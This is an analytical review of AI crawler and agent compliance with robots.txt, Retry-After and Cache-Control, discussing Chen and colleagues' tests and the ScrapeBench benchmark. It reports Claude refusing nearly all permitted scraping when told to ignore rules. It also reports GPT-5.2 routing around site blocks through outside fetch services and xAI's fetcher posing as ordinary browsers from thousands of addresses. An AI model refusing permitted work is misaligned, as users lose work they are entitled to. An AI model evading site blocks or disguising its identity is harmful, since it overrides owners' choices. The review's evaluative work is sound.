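TollBit also found that bots ignored the rules of the median European site nearly three times as often as those of the median North American site, according to Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds*. The median European site also received four times as much AI traffic, according to the same report. If "nearly three times as often" is a count of violations rather than a rate, European sites may have had fewer violations per request.

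Nobody has explained the difference in traffic. Olivia Joslin, TollBit's co-founder, suggested that AI companies want text in more languages. Grzegorz Piechota, a researcher at the news media association INMA, thought the mix of publishers that use TollBit might be the cause. Only 456 of the 3,906 publishers were European. In Cloudflare's data, North America had more bot requests, but bots made up a larger share of traffic to European publishers. DataDome, which sells bot protection, found no consistent gap between the regions.

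### What violation dashboards can count

Site owners can now check crawler compliance on their own sites instead of relying on an industry average. In October 2025, Cloudflare added a page to its customer dashboard that lists crawlers requesting disallowed paths. The page shows each crawler's name and operator, the path, the rule broken and the number of violations, according to Cloudflare's *New Robots.txt tab for tracking crawler compliance*. Southern (2026) reports in *Microsoft Clarity Now Flags Bots That Ignore Robots.txt* that Microsoft added a similar feature, with filters by bot and operator, to its website analytics service, Clarity, in June 2026.

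Such tools are good at finding a declared bot that repeatedly requests a page it shouldn't. They can also help site owners find their own mistakes. For example, Cloudflare's page shows the status code each site returns for robots.txt, so an owner may discover that the file was missing and no rule applied.

A violation count has the same weaknesses as TollBit's numerator. It leaves out bots that the software misidentifies as people, and it may include requests from a bot whose cached copy of robots.txt was still valid. Without the bot's total number of requests, a site owner can't tell whether 500 violations came from a crawler that ignores robots.txt or from one that rarely breaks it in millions of visits.

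Calling a ChatGPT-User request a "violation" assumes that robots.txt applies to it, which OpenAI disputes. Site owners can at least filter their logs by bot instead of by operator, because a total for OpenAI would combine ChatGPT-User, which the company exempts, with GPTBot, which it says site owners can control.

A simpler log can be useful if it verifies each bot's identity. Newswire's *What AI bots did on a New Zealand news site* (2026) reports 11 days of data from a plugin that checks each AI bot against its operator's published addresses or through reverse DNS, then labels every request as verified, spoofed or unverified. Newswire counted 12,396 AI requests in September 2026, with the most coming from Applebot, ChatGPT-User and Claude-User, and 194 visits from people who clicked through from an AI assistant. That is 64 requests per visit, a lower ratio than TollBit's even though it includes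 crawlers that never send visitors. Eleven days of data from one small site are not enough to show which ratio is typical.

### From asking to blocking

The practical remedy for site owners who object to user-triggered fetchers is to block them rather than rely on robots.txt. In October 2026, the search consultant Fox (2026) advised site owners in *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers* to use robots.txt for training and search crawlers, but to return a 403 error to user-triggered fetchers, because most of them ignore the file. IAB Australia, an advertising industry body, had reached a similar conclusion in July, according to PPC Land.

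Blocking a bot by name with a 403 error works only if the bot identifies itself and stops when refused. ChatGPT-User did both when Cloudflare tested it in August 2025. Site owners can therefore still enforce a block on declared fetchers whose operators won't honor it voluntarily.

Cloudflare has made that decision the default for some of its customers. Since September 15, 2026, for domains new to its network, it has blocked "Agent" bots on pages with advertisements. The category includes ChatGPT-User and browser agents, such as Claude operating Chrome. Cloudflare reasons that an advertisement is a sign that the owner meant the page for people. If Cloudflare recognizes a fetcher, the block applies whether or not RFC 9309 covers that fetcher.

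Reuters and Time block AI bots by default and allow only those on an approved list, Southern (2026) reported in June in *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers*. The Wall Street Journal has since begun disallowing bots by default, according to Deck (2026) in *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*. This default covers new bots as soon as they appear, without the publisher having to add each one to a blocklist.

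Blocking AI crawlers may reduce a publisher's human traffic. Researchers at Rutgers and Wharton found that news publishers who disallowed AI crawlers in robots.txt lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks, PPC Land reports. The decline appeared in data on people's browsing, so it was not only a drop in bot visits.

Some small publishers have decided that blocking AI bots isn't worth the effort. Plagiarism Today's *Why I'm Giving Up on Blocking AI Bots (For Now)* (2026) reports that the site checked the major AI companies' tools and found its content in all of them, despite robots.txt rules both on its server and at the network that delivers its pages. This doesn't prove that every company's crawler broke the rules, since the content may have reached some of the tools by other routes.

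Nakashima (2026), in *AI bots ignored our "do not enter" sign*, reported on November 20 that Bay City News, which covers the San Francisco Bay Area, had instead found a way to block the bots after they ignored its instructions. He objected that AI services were repurposing journalism for their users without credit. Even if the newsroom can keep recognized bots off its own site, AI services can still use stories they obtain elsewhere without crediting it.

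## How AI search services treat publishers' instructions

A publisher's log records a fetcher's request for a page, but not the question that prompted it or what the assistant did with the text. Researchers can learn more by asking the questions themselves and running the websites that the answers depend on, as Chen and colleagues did from September to November 2026. They tested how ten consumer chat apps and the developer programming interfaces (APIs) of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which makes Grok, treat robots.txt and the Retry-After and Cache-Control headers.

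### A tag in every address

The team ran two test websites. Cloudflare relayed the traffic to one of them and the other answered visitors directly, so a result that appeared on both was unlikely to come from Cloudflare. For most tests, each question contained an address that nobody had used before, ending in a tag for that service and trial. An invented example would be:

```
https://example.org/4821.html?probe=xai-0173
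```

xAI almost certainly made any request for this address to answer that one question, whatever name or network appears in the log. The tag also controlled when a service first fetched a page, because no service reused an old copy when the address contained a new tag.

Each page also contained secret codes. The researchers' software calculated them from a secret key, the page's number, the position in the text and the version of the page, so a model could not guess them. The researchers typically asked for the code at a certain depth in the document. A correct code proves that the service had the text of that page and shows whether it had the old or new version. If the code is correct but the log has no matching request, the service answered from a stored copy.

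Google's API was unreliable on the test sites and sometimes failed for weeks before it read a page. Chen and colleagues therefore left it out of most of the controlled tests and compared it with the others on public pages.

### Which services read robots.txt

Claude-User, Anthropic's fetcher, had read robots.txt before 99.9% of its page requests. To find out how long it kept the file, the researchers asked about a new page every ten minutes. Claude-User downloaded robots.txt again after 60 to 70 minutes, so it should detect a new rule within about an hour. RFC 9309 allows it to keep the file for up to 24 hours.

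ChatGPT-User never requested robots.txt. It could still follow a site's rules if another OpenAI crawler read them and passed them on, but nothing in the study suggests this happens.

Chen and colleagues say in their abstract that OpenAI and xAI do not honor robots.txt, but their evidence does not establish this for xAI. A fetcher requests robots.txt on its own initiative, always at the same address, so the researchers cannot add a tag to the address to identify the fetcher. They can usually identify it by its user-agent string instead, but xAI's fetcher presents itself as an ordinary browser, so any robots.txt request it made would look like one from an unrelated visitor. The study found no request that it could attribute to xAI, but xAI may still have made one.

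Future researchers could avoid this problem by giving each service its own subdomain. Every host has a separate robots.txt, so a fetcher requesting a page on k7q2.example.org would have to look for the rules at k7q2.example.org/robots.txt. If the researchers had given that host name only to xAI, they could attribute the request for the file as easily as the request for the page.

For the ten consumer apps, the researchers typed every question by hand and checked whether the app had requested robots.txt before its first page:

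| Result | Number of apps |
|---|---|
| Read robots.txt first | 1 |
| No request attributed to the app | 5, including ChatGPT |
| Unclear | 2 (Claude and Meta AI) |
| Fetched no page | 2 |

Claude counts as unclear because Claude-User had requested robots.txt 51 minutes earlier, during the API tests. Claude-User keeps the file for about an hour, so the app may have relied on that copy. Before Meta AI fetched its page, a request arrived under the name FacebookExternalHit, but from a different address. The researchers had to attribute these requests by name and address, so a "no" for an app that poses as a browser has the same weakness as the result for xAI's API.

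The study's main limit is that robots.txt on both test sites allowed every visitor to fetch everything. When the researchers moved on to public websites, they dropped 93 of the 1,272 remaining candidates because those sites didn't allow all four services' fetchers. This was considerate toward the owners, but it means the study never tested a service against a rule that blocked it. The study can therefore show which services read robots.txt, but not whether Claude-User would have obeyed a Disallow rule.

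### xAI's fetcher

OpenAI's requests all came from one Microsoft network, and Anthropic's came from two networks belonging to Google and Amazon. xAI's 8,286 requests came from 7,774 different addresses on about 1,260 networks. Around half of xAI's requests carried a user-agent string for Safari on a Mac, and the rest carried one for Chrome on a Mac.

Chen and colleagues found that a public database classed the networks behind 82% of xAI's requests as internet service providers. They also checked a random sample of 100 requests by hand and traced 62 to internet or phone companies and 38 to hosting companies. About half of the providers were in South America. Traffic from such networks often passes through other people's home connections, but many phone companies also rent out servers, so the researchers could not exactly separate home traffic from server traffic.

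Two other tests found the same pattern in the Grok app. PPC Land's *AI agents caught masquerading as humans to bypass website defenses* reports that in a December 2025 test by the bot-protection company DataDome, Grok made 16 requests from 12 IP addresses, and none of the requests named xAI. In a July 2026 test, Grok's requests came from 17 addresses.

xAI does have a crawler with a name. Known Agents' *What is xAI-SearchBot?* describes xAI-SearchBot as an index crawler that is expected to follow robots.txt. But xAI's documentation gives no name for the fetcher that opens pages while Grok answers a question, so a site owner has nothing to put on a user-agent line. Blocking by address hardly works either, since almost every request comes from a new one. Nor do limits on the number of requests per address, because few addresses make a second request. In the formula that Kim and colleagues used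 for crawl delay, an address that makes a single request counts as compliant, so xAI's fetcher would score almost perfectly.

Site owners have one way to recognize a fetcher that identifies itself as a browser, which is to check whether it downloads and runs a page's scripts. A person's browser normally does both, but Chen and colleagues saw no sign that the fetchers of OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI do either. A visitor that identifies itself as Safari but downloads only a page's text is probably not Safari, although blocking every such visitor would also block people who turn scripts off.

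### Repeated requests and Retry-After

To test Retry-After, the researchers had their servers refuse requests with status code 503 or 429 and ask for a wait of ten seconds. They also tried other faults. These are the numbers of requests that arrived for a single question:

| Server's response | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 503, wait ten seconds | 3–4 | 1 | 5–7 |
| 429, wait ten seconds | 1 | 1 | 5–7 |
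| 404, page not found | 1 | 1 | 4–7 |
| Connection dropped | 3–5 | 1–3 | 6–8 |
| Endless redirect | 2 | 10 | 57–77 |

OpenAI's fetcher clearly violated the ten-second Retry-After delay by retrying too soon after the 503 response. It didn't retry after the 429 response, and Anthropic's fetcher didn't retry after either response. Chen and colleagues summarize these results by saying that no service acts on Retry-After.

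That summary is fair only if complying requires a service to come back. http.dev's *Retry-After* defines the header as the time a client needs to wait before making a follow-up request, which sets a minimum wait for clients that return but doesn't require them to return. By this definition, Anthropic complied by not returning, and an overloaded server would get the pause the header specifies. But the result doesn't show that Anthropic's software heeds the header, because a program that gives up after every error would behave the same way. Chen and colleagues seem to accept this distinction later in the paper, where they name only OpenAI and xAI as ignoring Retry-After.

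The case against xAI is weaker than the one against OpenAI. Its requests overlapped, so they were parallel attempts rather than retries, and xAI probably sent some of them before it received the first refusal. xAI also sends several requests for a page that works normally, which burdens the server whether or not xAI obeys Retry-After. If xAI requests a 2 MB page five to seven times, the site sends 10 to 14 MB for one answer, although xAI reads only the first half megabyte of the page.

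Other automated visitors do use the header. MDN's *Retry-After*, a reference page for web developers, notes that support varies and that Googlebot follows it.

AI search services can also take too long to return to a page that has been repaired. In a separate test, the researchers let a page fail during the first question, repaired it, and then asked again. Anthropic did not request the repaired page during the test, which ran for up to about 11 hours, and Claude's answers kept describing it as broken. OpenAI waited about 25 minutes before fetching the working page, and in 70% of those trials the answer still quoted the old error. xAI detected the repair promptly after a 503 error, but not after a 404. A brief server failure can therefore keep a publisher's content out of some assistants' answers for hours, even though the server's log shows no further errors.

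### Copies that outlast Cache-Control

Besides setting a time limit with max-age, a site can use Cache-Control to restrict who may keep a copy and when they may reuse it. "No-store" means a cache should not keep a copy. "Private" means one person's browser may keep a copy but a shared cache should not. "No-cache", despite its name, allows storage but requires a check with the site before each reuse.

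Chen and colleagues served pages with 19 header settings and asked the AI services about each page again at intervals of up to 80 minutes. OpenAI reused every page for about 30 minutes and then fetched it again, regardless of the header setting. TollBit had found the same 30-minute period for ChatGPT in 2025. xAI did not fetch any page again during the test, but in a longer experiment it did so after 32 to 33 hours.

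Anthropic's fetcher changed its behavior during the study. On October 7 and 15, it reused pages regardless of the Cache-Control header. In all six runs from October 17 to 21, it fetched no-store pages again for every question but still reused pages marked private or no-cache. Anthropic could evidently follow the no-store instruction without a new standard. The change also shows that such findings can quickly go out of date.

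Anthropic's fetcher still did not respect no-store on every site. The US standards institute NIST runs a public beacon that publishes a new random number every minute and marks its page no-store. In most rounds of a later test, Anthropic answered from a copy of the beacon that was more than ten days old. It had retrieved that copy on October 24, a week after its fetcher began to respect no-store on the test sites. Chen and colleagues could not explain the difference.

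The team used the beacon and seven other public counters to estimate how far behind the services usually were. Because a counter only goes up, the team could tell how old a value was. Google was almost always current. OpenAI was typically about an hour behind, xAI about eight hours and Anthropic about eleven. Pages with strict headers were no fresher than pages with none.

Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* says that the tool caches pages and may not return the latest version. The tool also reports when it retrieved each page, which neither OpenAI nor xAI did in these tests. The developer sees that time, but the person reading the answer usually doesn't. Classmethod's *The story about how Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the* describes a user who asked Claude about a size limit in Slack. Claude answered 101 rows and 10,000 characters, cited the correct page, and repeated the figures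 when asked to check again. The page gave 201 rows and 20,000 characters. The user concluded that an old cached copy was the most likely cause.

It is debatable whether Cache-Control covers what these services store. The rules apply to copies of what a server sent, and an AI service may keep only some or all of the text it extracted from the page. Chen and colleagues could not see what form the stored content took. In their tests, Anthropic and xAI kept giving the old version of a changed page for a day or more, so readers could still be shown a false accusation after a newspaper had corrected it. OpenAI began to give the new version after about 30 minutes, but even when its fetcher had just downloaded the update, about 60% of the answers still quoted the old text. The researchers suspect that OpenAI answers from the copy it already has and uses the new download for the next question.

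### What one fetch in the log stands for

The "private" setting matters because several services share their copies between customers. In every API trial, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reused a page fetched for one account to serve a different account, including when the second request came from the United States. Among eight consumer apps, Claude and ChatGPT shared pages between separate logins and Gemini did not, as in TollBit's 2025 test. Mistral's assistant also shared pages every time, and Grok shared them in two of three trials. DeepSeek, Meta AI and Alibaba's Qwen fetched the page again each time.

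Sharing might expose one person's private page to another, so the researchers also tested links containing a personal code, like those in marketing emails. They found no leak. OpenAI and xAI treated each person's link as a separate page. Anthropic removed some of the codes before downloading anything, so everyone received the same general version. The test covered only codes in the address, not pages behind a login.

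For publishers, sharing means that the number of fetches says little about the number of answers. Suppose that people ask one service about a news article once a minute for 24 hours, and that all of them share one copy:

| How long the service keeps the copy | Fetches | Answers per fetch |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1,440 | 1 |
| 30 minutes | 48 | 30 |
| More than a day | 1 | 1,440 |

The questions and the readers are the same in each row. These numbers are only an illustration, because Chen and colleagues measured how long copies last and who shares them, but not how often real users ask about the same page, which only the companies know. The log can also overcount questions, since xAI sends several requests for one question.

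Reusing stored copies of pages affects most of the counts that publishers rely on. A site that charges for each fetch may receive a single payment for a thousand answers. A dashboard may show one violation for a disallowed page that an assistant then quotes all day. TollBit's ratio of fetches to human visitors is also hard to compare across companies, because a service that keeps copies longer makes fewer fetches for the same number of answers.

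Stored copies can also make robots.txt less effective, even when a service obeys it. If a publisher disallows Claude-User, the fetcher should stop visiting within about an hour. But Anthropic kept every ordinary web page in the retention test for more than three days. Unless Anthropic checks robots.txt again before reusing a copy, Claude could keep quoting the page long after the visits stop. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens.

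### Twelve assistants and a disallowed page

In July 2026, the search marketing site Search Engine World ran the kind of test that Chen and colleagues left out. Its article *Do AI Assistants Actually Respect Your robots.txt?* describes how staff created two secret pages on a small website for each of 12 assistants. Robots.txt allowed one page of each pair and disallowed the other. Staff pasted its two addresses into each assistant's chat, asked for a summary and for a reference number hidden in the text, and watched the server log.

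Three of the 12 left the disallowed page alone:

| Assistant | Visitor in the log | Fetched the disallowed page? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT-User | No |
| Claude | Claude-User | No |
| Perplexity | Perplexity-User | No |
| Mistral | MistralAI-User | Yes |
| Meta AI | meta-webindexer | Yes |
| Gemini | A general Google name | Yes |
| Microsoft Copilot | Chrome on Linux, from the scraping company Diffbot | Yes |
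| Grok | Browsers on a Mac, 17 addresses | Yes |
| DeepSeek | Firefox on Linux, from Huawei's cloud | Yes |
| Qwen | Chrome, from several countries | Yes |
| ERNIE (Baidu) | Baiduspider and various false names | Yes |
| Kimi (Moonshot) | Browsers, 10 addresses | Yes |

The paired pages improve on earlier tests, in which an assistant might have avoided a disallowed page because it couldn't open any page on the site. Here, the three compliant assistants all fetched the allowed page. Because each address was secret, the log would also have shown visits by an assistant under any name. Cloudflare had accused Perplexity of returning disguised as Chrome when a site refused its declared fetcher. No such visitor requested the disallowed page in this test, but this site had only asked Perplexity to stay away, whereas Cloudflare had blocked it.

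The services that identified themselves were mostly the ones that obeyed publishers' instructions, with Mistral the clearest exception. Meta's fetcher used a name other than the documented Meta-ExternalFetcher, as it had in Liu and colleagues' 2024 test. Search Engine World warns that visits like Grok's and Kimi's can't be distinguished from human visits in a log file. But Grok's visits, at least, probably can be if its fetcher never requests the scripts that a real browser would.

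The nine failures are good evidence that those assistants will fetch a disallowed page. Such fetches are also the easiest to defend, because a person chose the exact page and pasted its address. The test doesn't show how the assistants treat disallowed pages they find on their own.

The three passes are much less certain. Search Engine World ran one round on one site, and an assistant that ignores robots.txt half the time would have an even chance of passing. The article doesn't report which assistants requested robots.txt, so a pass could have another cause. It is also inconsistent about the reference numbers, since it says that every fetched page produced the right number but also that Perplexity fetched a page and then told the user it couldn't open the page. This doesn't change the results in the table, because the log shows whether a visit took place, but it is a reason to want the raw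 records.

The two studies' findings on Claude are consistent. As Anthropic promises in its policy, Claude's fetcher stayed off a disallowed page in July, and it read robots.txt before nearly every page in the autumn. Perplexity's pass is more surprising, since the company says its fetcher generally ignores robots.txt.

ChatGPT's pass is the hardest to explain. ChatGPT-User was not reading robots.txt when Chen and colleagues began their tests two months later, and it had often reached disallowed pages in TollBit data reported by PPC Land. OpenAI may have changed the program after July, or another of its crawlers may have supplied the rules. Given TollBit's figures, it seems at least as likely that ChatGPT failed to open that one page for an unrelated reason. Repeating the paired test a few dozen times, with a separate subdomain for each assistant and a record of every request for robots.txt,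 would probably show which explanation is right.

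## ScrapeBench and whether AI models decline prohibited scraping

Whether ChatGPT-User reads robots.txt depends on how OpenAI programmed it, not on the language model that writes ChatGPT's answers. Chen and colleagues treat compliance as the vendor's decision. Developers of many other agents give a model a general tool for downloading pages and let it choose which pages to open, so compliance depends on the model's judgment.

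*ScrapeBench* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) tested whether AI models decline prohibited scraping by asking six of them to automatically collect content from popular websites, most of which prohibit it. Its main finding is that, given a plain request, most of the models complied with fewer than 5% of the prohibitions.

### How the test works

The researchers started with the 3,000 most visited websites in Chrome's usage data for February 2026. They removed adult sites, sites not mainly in English, sites they couldn't reach from the United States, and sites that allow scraping only under certain conditions, such as non-commercial use. Of the remaining 1,895 sites, they labeled 1,626 as "explicitly prohibited" because the terms of service, robots.txt or both prohibited scraping. The other 269 had no such prohibition.

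The six models, all current in early 2026, were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Max. Each had one tool, which downloaded the page at a given address, and could use it up to five times per site.

The researchers counted a model as scraping if it fetched any page other than robots.txt or a legal page. They classified each trial as one of four outcomes: "violation" if the model scraped a prohibited site, "compliance" if it declined to scrape a prohibited site, "permissible" if it scraped a permitted site, and "over-refusal" if it declined to scrape a permitted site.

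Every prompt told the model to scrape the site's landing page. Seven of the eight prompts then added something:

| What the prompt added | Compliance on prohibited sites |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Near zero for five models, 11% for Grok |
| A note that most sites have scraping policies | At most 5.7% |
| An instruction to comply with robots.txt and the terms | Claude 40.1%, Gemini 26.8% |
| Links to both documents | Claude 41.5%, Gemini 16.6%, GPT 14.2%, Grok 7.9%, Qwen 7.6%, Kimi 4.7% |
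| The text of both documents | Claude 83.6%, Gemini 75.2%, GPT 73.9%, Qwen 2.9% |
| The text and an instruction to comply | Claude 82.4% |
| The text, the links and a legal warning | Claude 85.9%, Gemini 85.7%, Kimi 62.7%, GPT 60.6%, Grok 59.7%, Qwen 13.8% |
| An instruction to ignore both documents | Claude 99.7%, Gemini 41.6%, GPT 11.7%, Kimi 9.5%, Qwen 1.7%, Grok 0.6% |

Where a row omits a model, Imperial and colleagues show its result only in a chart.

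Pasting in the rules made far more difference than telling the models to follow them. Few users would go to that trouble, so the researchers suggest that AI companies could be required to build similar instructions into their products.

The legal warning said that failing to comply might breach a contract or violate computer crime law. Gemini, Kimi, Grok and Qwen each complied most often when given this warning, but GPT-5.2 complied less often than when given the pasted text alone. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) found that mentioning a penalty can reduce compliance. In its experiments, simulated purchasing agents were told to buy only from certified suppliers, which cost nearly twice as much as the others. Ten of the 12 models always obeyed when the requirement was stated plainly. When the prompt also mentioned a small fine and an unlikely audit, Gemini 3 Flash's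 compliance fell from 100% to 34%, apparently because it treated the rule as a cost to weigh against the savings.

The same thing may have happened with GPT-5.2, but the scraping prompt contained no amount for a model to consider. It also added links, which GPT-5.2 often opened even though it already had the text. The linked content may have changed its decision.

### Telling a model to ignore the rules

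Claude obeyed the rules on 99.7% of sites that prohibited scraping when the user told it to ignore robots.txt and the site's terms, but on 40.1% when the user told it to follow them. Gemini also obeyed more often when told to ignore the rules (41.6%) than when told to follow them (26.8%). GPT-5.2 and Kimi obeyed more often when told to ignore the rules than with the neutral prompt, and only Grok clearly obeyed less often.

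*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) found a similar pattern in agents choosing images for commercial projects. All seven proprietary models chose copyrighted images less often when the user told them not to worry about licenses than when the user didn't mention licensing. The researchers suggest that any mention of copyright may make these models more careful. The four open-weights models, which anyone can download and run, became less careful.

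Claude also refused to scrape 98.5% of the permitted sites when told to ignore the rules. Imperial and colleagues read its replies and found blanket refusals, with no attempt to work out whether the site prohibited scraping. A user who asks an agent to ignore rules gives it some reason for suspicion, but refusing outright is a poor substitute for checking the rules. Claude could have checked and found that these sites did not prohibit scraping.

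Imperial and colleagues give the 98.5% in the abstract without saying that it comes from this one prompt. They wrote in an earlier version for the ICML conference that agents "regularly refuse" lawful scraping, but later softened this to "sometimes refuse". The second wording fits the results better, since Claude's over-refusal rate was 16.4% with a simple instruction to comply and 8.2% with the rules pasted in.

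A compliance rate means little without the refusal rate on permitted sites, because a model that refuses everything scores 100%. The difference between the two rates shows how well a model tells the sites apart:

| Model and prompt | Declined, prohibited sites | Declined, permitted sites | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, told to comply | 40.1% | 16.4% | 23.7 |
| Claude, rules pasted in | 83.6% | 8.2% | 75.4 |
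| Claude, told to ignore the rules | 99.7% | 98.5% | 1.2 |
| Gemini, told to comply | 26.8% | 12.6% | 14.2 |
| Gemini, rules pasted in | 75.2% | 1.5% | 73.7 |
| Gemini, told to ignore the rules | 41.6% | 27.7% | 13.9 |

By this measure, Claude's worst result in the table is the one where its compliance score was nearly perfect. Both models distinguished the sites well when they had the text of the rules.

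### Reading without obeying

When the prompt linked to the rules, GPT-5.2 fetched robots.txt in 100% of trials on prohibited sites and the terms in 82.8%, but complied in only 14.2%. The other five models also fetched robots.txt in at least 60% of trials, and none complied in more than 41.5%. Imperial and colleagues conclude that models that check the rules don't reliably follow them.

A model that requested the rules may not have seen the prohibition. The tool returned only the first 8,000 characters of a page, and code might have taken up much of that space, whereas the prompts with pasted text included up to 100,000 characters of the terms. A sentence about scraping halfway through a long document would appear in the pasted version but not in the downloaded one. Some of GPT-5.2's rise from 14.2% to 73.9% may therefore have come from being able to see the rule.

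Some of the links were also wrong. The appendix describes four of Claude's trials in detail, and the link didn't return the site's general terms of use in any of them. Microsoft's link led to a page about recycling. Claude found that robots.txt allowed it to fetch the landing page, did so, and told the user that it couldn't check the actual terms. The researchers counted this as a violation. The recycling page has "/legal/" in its address, so by their criteria Claude had also checked the terms.

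For the car rental company Budget, robots.txt again allowed the landing page, and the terms didn't load because the page needed JavaScript. This time Claude declined, which the researchers counted as an over-refusal. Claude made opposite choices in the two trials with almost the same information, but it could have reached the right answer in either one only by guessing.

Four examples are too few to show how common such problems were. The researchers could find out by checking every link and letting the tool return whole documents. If compliance still stayed near 14%, that would be much stronger evidence that GPT-5.2 reads rules and disregards them.

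The models' explanations also suggest that many of them treated the scraping as permitted. The researchers sampled 1,260 violations from the seven prompts that didn't tell the model to ignore the rules, and found a stated reason in 535. In 69.7% of those, the model cited robots.txt as permitting scraping and disregarded the terms. In another 18.5%, it misread the terms as permitting scraping. Only 0.9% treated the terms as not legally binding.

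Imperial and colleagues say that models break the rules "primarily due to misinterpreting" the terms, but by their own count, models disregarded the terms much more often than they misinterpreted them. A model's explanation may also differ from what caused its behavior, and more than half of the sampled violations came with no explanation. By contrast, Okamoto and colleagues' purchasing agents mentioned the rule in 96% of more than 6,000 violations. Those agents had the rule in their instructions and justified not following it, while most of the scraping models that gave a reason treated the scraping as permitted.

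### Which rules the models broke

A model that correctly concludes that robots.txt permits a fetch has complied with robots.txt. ScrapeBench still counts a violation if the terms of service prohibit scraping, and that was the situation on most of the prohibited sites:

| | robots.txt prohibits | robots.txt does not prohibit |
|---|---|---|
| Terms prohibit | 501 | 1,024 |
| Terms do not prohibit | 101 | 269 |

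Of the 1,626 sites that prohibited scraping, 602 (37%) did so in robots.txt. A model that followed robots.txt perfectly but did not check the terms would therefore score 37% for compliance. Under the neutral prompt, most models' compliance was close to zero, so about 63% of their violations must have been on sites whose robots.txt did not prohibit the fetch.

The models did not simply follow robots.txt either. When the prompt included links, GPT-5.2 complied on 14.2% of prohibited sites, or about 231. Even if all of these were among the 602 sites whose robots.txt the researchers had labeled as prohibiting scraping, GPT-5.2 scraped at least 371 of the 602.

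But that label covers files that may not have applied to the agent. Imperial and colleagues used it if robots.txt disallowed the whole site for everyone or disallowed a named AI crawler such as ClaudeBot. Their tool identified itself as AcademicResearchBot. Under RFC 9309, a file that disallows only ClaudeBot permits AcademicResearchBot to fetch everything, whichever model is using the tool. Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic has three bots with separate names, so a rule for ClaudeBot doesn't cover all of them.

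A thoughtful agent might still take a ban on every well-known AI crawler as a sign that the site's owner doesn't want it there. A ban on ClaudeBot alone is much weaker evidence, because the owner may object to AI training but still welcome an AI assistant acting for a person.

The paper doesn't report how many of the 602 files disallow all crawlers. Many probably don't, because a popular site that did so would have to exempt search engines to stay in their results. In the appendix's random sample of 100 sites, robots.txt prohibits scraping on 17 of 20 news sites but only 2 of 20 shops. This is consistent with publishers blocking AI companies by name.

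The label for terms of service is also broad. The researchers had GPT-5.2 classify the terms and told it to count any ban on copying, reproducing or distributing content as a ban on scraping, even if the terms never mentioned bots. Such a clause could also apply to a person who saves an article. The researchers labeled 15% of the sites by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 97.9% of the terms. Because they used the same criteria, the agreement shows that GPT-5.2 followed those criteria, but it doesn't show that "explicitly prohibited" fairly describes every site.

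The results section and the appendices don't give separate compliance rates for robots.txt and the terms. The researchers released the labels for each site and the experimental results, so anyone could calculate these rates. A fair test of robots.txt would include only sites that disallow AcademicResearchBot, either by name or through the asterisk group.

### Whether loading one page is scraping

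In ScrapeBench, a violation is a single download of a landing page, of which the model sees at most 8,000 characters. Law firms and website owners often mean something larger by scraping. Ropes & Gray's *Web Scraping in the Age of AI* (2026) describes businesses and researchers using it to collect data at scale, for example to compare prices. But its definition of screen scraping, the automated extraction of data displayed on a screen, sets no minimum amount, so one page could qualify.

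The user in these trials also asked the model to "scrape" the page, a word many sites' terms use for what they prohibit, so a cautious model could reasonably stop and check. If the user had asked what was on the site's front page today, the model would probably have made the same request to the same server, and many people would consider that ordinary browsing. Running the test with both wordings would show whether models react to the word or to the action.

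A person chose each site and the agent opened one page of it, which is when an assistant is most like a browser. Low compliance here is therefore weak evidence that the same models would copy an entire archive against its owner's wishes. The researchers themselves sent automated requests to all 1,895 sites, waiting two seconds between trials, and described this traffic as within the bounds of legitimate research.

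More worrying for site owners, GPT-5.2 retrieved content from 409 sites (21.6%) through outside services such as r.jina.ai, which download a page and pass on its text. The researchers report that 2.6% of the sites had initially blocked the agent. In those cases, GPT-5.2 seems to have worked around the block, as Cloudflare accused Perplexity of doing. The site's log would show the outside service, not AcademicResearchBot. Imperial and colleagues count retrieval through these services the same as direct access, so the compliance rates don't show it.

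### How people did on the same task

Imperial and colleagues also recruited 180 people in the United States and asked each of them to choose between "Scrape this site" and "Do not scrape" for 15 sites. Clicking "Scrape this site" only displayed a saved copy of the page. Half the participants saw prohibited sites and half saw permitted ones. Within each half, 30 people received each of three prompts.

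The abstract says that people complied at rates comparable to those of AI agents. That holds for only one of the three prompts:

| Prompt | People | Six models |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 48.9% | Near zero to 11% |
| Links to the rules | 57.3% | 4.7% to 41.5%, average 15.4% |
| Legal warning | 65.1% | 13.8% to 85.9%, average 61.4% |

People complied far more often than the models unless the prompt included the legal warning. But their compliance under the neutral prompt doesn't show that they understood the rules better than the models did. Under that prompt, the screen had no links to the rules, and people declined to scrape 38.9% of the permitted sites, only ten percentage points less than for the prohibited ones. Someone pressing one of the two buttons at random would have complied about half the time.

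The models were told to scrape and had to refuse on their own initiative, while the human participants were shown refusal as one of two equal options. A closer comparison would give the models the same two options or give people a scraping job they could decline only by objecting.

With the legal warning, the gap between prohibited and permitted sites grew to about 19 points for human participants. For Claude and Gemini, the gap was about 75 points when they had the text of the rules. At least with that text, the models distinguished prohibited sites from permitted ones much better than the participants did.

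The effect of the warning on people is also less certain than the paper suggests. Imperial and colleagues report a highly significant difference between the three prompts on prohibited sites (p < 0.001), using a chi-squared test that treats the 450 decisions under each prompt as independent. They weren't independent, because each person made 15 decisions and tended to repeat the same choice. The researchers estimate that this increased the variance by a factor of 5.69. A rough correction divides the test statistic by that factor:

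```
24.19 / 5.69 = 4.25
p = about 0.12
```

Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in eight. The warning may well have made people more careful, but 30 participants per prompt are too few to be confident that it did.

People opened the documents less often than the models did. When they had links, they opened the terms in 38.9% of decisions about prohibited sites and robots.txt in 25.8%. Participants who read the terms complied 67.1% of the time, compared with 55.7% for those who didn't. The researchers conclude that people act on what they read, but careful people may be more likely both to open the terms and to decline.

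People did much better in Copyright-Bench when they were clearly told to respect intellectual property. They chose a copyrighted image in at most 6.6% of trials on any task, while every model did so in at least 9.6%. Each image in that test carried a short copyright notice, which is easier to find than one sentence in a long legal document. That may explain part of the difference.

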